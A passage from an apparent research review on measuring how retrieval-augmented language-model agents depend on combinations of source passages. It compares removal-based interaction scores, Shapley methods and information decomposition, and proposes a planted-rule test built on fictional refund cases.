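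Jain and Vedam also ran all the removals needed to calculate an interaction, using 51 questions for which the search had found two labelled passages. Removing one passage lowered F1 by 0.205, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. They call this synergy and conclude that single removals can understate dependence when passages are "jointly necessary".

Removing one passage at a time understates the dependence because, on average, the passages partly replace each other. The interaction is 0.205 + 0.186 − 0.493 = −0.10. Jain and Vedam describe 13.7% of the questions as strongly complementary, but in those questions removing either passage did no harm and removing both did, so either passage was sufficient. A report of a "non-additive" effect therefore has to include its sign.

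### What each standard of proof can refute

Researchers use four main kinds of evidence to defend a score.

| Standard | What it can refute | What it cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | A claim that the method finds the passages a question was meant to need | A score for a model that reached the answer another way |
| Prediction of unseen removals | A surrogate that wrongly predicts the effect of new combinations | An interaction that the removal operation itself creates |
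| Shuffled controls | A positive score that unrelated data would also produce | A score that misses real synergy |
| Planted rules | A method that gets a known case wrong | A method that handles simple rules but fails on natural text |

Labels usually record which passages matter, but not how they combine. Two passages would get the same labels whether each was sufficient alone or the answer needed both. *MaxShapley* also compares its ranking of sources with exact Shapley values. Agreement shows that the approximation is accurate, but exact Shapley values can't distinguish these two cases either.

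Predicting the effects of unseen removals is a stronger test because it uses the model being examined, but the surrogate and the test normally use the same removal operation. If an unnatural placeholder creates a false interaction between two irrelevant passages, a surrogate that includes this interaction will correctly predict the effects of new masks. The tester would have to repeat the test with a different operation to expose the error. Replay tests such as TRACER's avoid unnatural masks when they restore real tool outputs.

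Shuffling is useful mainly for rejecting scores. In the student essays, shuffled premises had more synergy than real ones, which showed that the synergy there didn't measure how arguments combine. If the real premises had scored higher, the difference could still have come from shared vocabulary or topic. An estimator that always reports zero would also pass every shuffling control.

A tester who plants a rule knows the right answer in advance. Trivedi and colleagues did something similar when they applied their probe to a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. Because this model couldn't link paragraphs, it should have scored nearly the same on the probe as on the original questions, and it did. CVX and BATCH did worse on their planted test, finding only about a quarter of the synergy.

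Testing a score on a system built to follow a known rule gives stronger evidence than testing it on a task whose correct answers follow that rule, because a system may do the task without using the rule. Suppose a refund is due only if two facts are both true, and each is independently true in half of the cases. An agent that reads only one fact, and approves the refund whenever that fact is true, will be right 75% of the time. A method that reports no joint dependence for this agent is correct, even though the task follows an AND rule.

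### A decisive test

A better test would combine fictional facts with planted rules and apply every approach to the same runs. The tester invents a shop whose products and orders have new names. A document states whether a product arrived sealed, and a tool reports whether the customer paid in advance. The facts are independent, and each is true in half of the cases. In the prompt, the tester gives one of three rules: a refund is due if both facts are true (AND), if at least one is true (OR), or if exactly one is true (XOR). The tester also instructs the agent to reply "can't tell" when the available facts don't determine whether a refund is due, so that lucky guesses don't count.

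Each of the two facts can be missing, true or false, which gives nine conditions. Deletion compares a fact with its absence, substitution compares it with its opposite, and information decomposition uses the four conditions in which both facts are present. The next table shows what each approach should report for a system that follows the rule. The interactions are calculated for a case in which both facts are true, with the system's verdict in that case as the target. Synergy and redundancy are calculated over all four combinations of true and false, and are the same under MMI and Bertschinger's measure.

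| Rule | Interaction, deletion | Interaction, substitution | Synergy (bits) | Redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| OR | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| XOR | +1 | +2 | 1 | 0 |

The methods give different numbers here even when they all work correctly. Information decomposition can't distinguish AND from OR, because it averages over all the cases, and the two rules differ only in which verdict needs both facts. The deletion scores for AND and OR swap when both facts are false rather than true. The tester should therefore compare each method's score with the value expected for that method, not with the other methods' scores.

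The first system to test should be an ordinary program that follows the rule, because its dependence on the sources is known exactly. If a method gives the wrong result for this program, the method is at fault. The tester can then replace the program with a language-model agent. The nine conditions show whether the agent follows the rule or takes a shortcut, but they aren't independent proof for the replay approach, because they are replays themselves.

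The material should be as difficult as a real evaluation. The facts should appear in long documents and tool outputs, alongside similar facts about other products, so that the agent can't just pick the only sentence of the right type. Estimators should receive the full texts rather than two bits. Adding a rule under which the agent reports both facts without combining them would expose methods that mistake copying for synergy. Testing the three main rules under nine conditions with 200 sets of invented facts takes 5,400 runs. Chance variation between runs would then give the average interaction for each rule a standard error of at most 0.07.

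No published study appears to have done all of this. Ross and colleagues used fictional facts, but every document was sufficient on its own and there was no tool. Tao and colleagues built questions that need every hop, which tests AND but not OR or XOR, and scored them only by deletion. Goodall and colleagues planted logic gates in small networks, not in a system that reads documents. *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a presentation on Shapley values for retrieved documents, considers complementary and synergistic documents but mentions Shapley interactions only as a possible "way forward".
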